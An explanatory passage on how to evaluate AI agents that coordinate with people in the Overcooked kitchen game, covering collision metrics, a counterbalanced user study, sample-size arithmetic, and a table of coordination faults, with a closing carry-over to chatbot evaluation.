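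Matching people's average pace may not be enough, because people also interpret pauses as signals. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) studied a cooperative task in which timing was the only way to communicate. People used timing sensibly as a signal and expected their partners to do the same. The slowed Overcooked agent paused for as long as a person would, but its pauses were unrelated to what was happening in the kitchen, so a person who interpreted one as hesitation would have been misled.

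### Counting collisions

Scores and ratings show that something went wrong, but often don't show what. Recordings of the games can help identify it. Kang and colleagues measured the number of collisions (attempted moves that the other player blocked) per soup delivered. After each game, they also asked people to rate the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7.

The training method penalizes the practice partners for approaching certain states, such as a particular position in the kitchen, so that they find other ways to do the job. In a study with 40 people that compared seven methods, agents trained with these partners had the highest scores, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings. Because they did best on all three measures, it is more likely that they coordinated better and didn't just cook faster.

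Collisions per delivery can be misleading on its own. If two pairs each collide six times, but one delivers six soups and the other delivers three, they score 1 and 2 even though they got in each other's way equally often. An agent that stands in a corner while the person delivers two soups gets the best possible score, 0. Collisions per minute and the number of deliveries are therefore worth reporting as well. These measures don't show which player moved aside, so the designer should also record that.

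Each person in this study played 35 one-minute games, one with each method in each of five kitchens. Such short games are good for comparing many agents, but they leave little time for either partner to adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to see whether agents adapted to their partners during a game.

### A test plan

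Suppose a designer has a new kitchen agent that has done well in cross-play and with a proxy. The following trial would take each person about an hour.

1. **Choose four partners.** A is the new agent at its own speed, B is the same agent slowed to human pace, C is an ordinary self-play agent at human pace, and D is another person. Comparing A with B tests the effect of speed, and comparing B with C tests the effect of training. D shows how well two people do.
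2. **Balance the order.** Give a quarter of the participants each of the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Every partner then appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others once. This matters because people improve with practice. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of games to the second, so an agent that always came second would have looked better than it was.
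3. **Recruit 40 people in pairs.** Both members of a pair follow the same order, so they are ready to play each other at the same time. Use five training runs of each agent, with one pair for each combination of run and order, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.
4. **Record a practice game alone.** This teaches the controls and shows the person's habits, such as which way she walks round the counter.
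5. **Play five two-minute games with each partner.** Analyse the first game separately from the last two.
6. **Collect ratings after each set of five games.** Ask how well the pair coordinated, whether she could predict her partner, how frustrating it was, and who did the adapting. At the end, ask which partner she would choose to work with again, and only then reveal which was which.

For a comparison within the same people, the number needed is roughly

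$$n\approx 7.84\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is how much that difference varies from person to person. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ at the usual 5% level. If σ is two soups and δ is one, the trial needs about 32 people, so 40 allows for some dropouts. Only ten people meet each partner before any other, which is too few to say much about complete beginners.

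The designer should write down the main comparison and the rules for excluding games before seeing any results, because exclusions can decide whether a difference is significant, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen study. Roessling and colleagues excluded people who didn't complete the main cooking actions. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it could also remove someone whose partner kept blocking the pot.

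The first game measures how well people work with an agent that is new to them, and the last two measure how well they work with it after some practice. Suppose people deliver five soups with the new agent in the first game and seven by the end, while people playing with the self-play agent go from three to seven. The two agents would be equally good for someone who uses one every day, but the new agent would be much better for a hospital robot that meets strangers all the time.

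The recordings should also show which faults remain.

| Fault | Sign in the recordings | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a partner who never comes | The agent stands still or repeats a move while a pot needs onions or a soup is ready | Pair it with a scripted cook who never does the missing job, and see whether it takes over |
| Repeated collisions | Blocked moves at the same spot in game after game | Compare A with B; if the collisions continue at human pace, speed is probably not the main cause |
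| The person doing all the adapting | The score rises while the agent's routes stay the same and the person abandons her own | Add a game in which she keeps to her usual route, and see whether the score falls |
| The person giving up | She contributes less in later games and reports a low workload | Show her a recording and ask why she stopped |

The third fault is the easiest to miss because the other measures improve. Suppose someone walks clockwise on 80% of laps when alone, and the agent always walks anticlockwise. By the fifth game, she walks clockwise on 10% of laps, and the average score has risen from 2 points a lap to 9. Collisions have nearly stopped, and she may rate the agent highly because she can now predict it. If she walks clockwise throughout the extra game, the score drops to zero.

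The same plan works for a chatbot with a few changes. Instead of counting blocked moves, the designer can count how often a user has to correct the same mistake. A chatbot that does nothing until the user provides details they don't have is like an agent that waits for a partner who never comes. If users' requests get longer and more explicit from one task to the next while the chatbot keeps making the same assumptions, the users are adapting to the chatbot.
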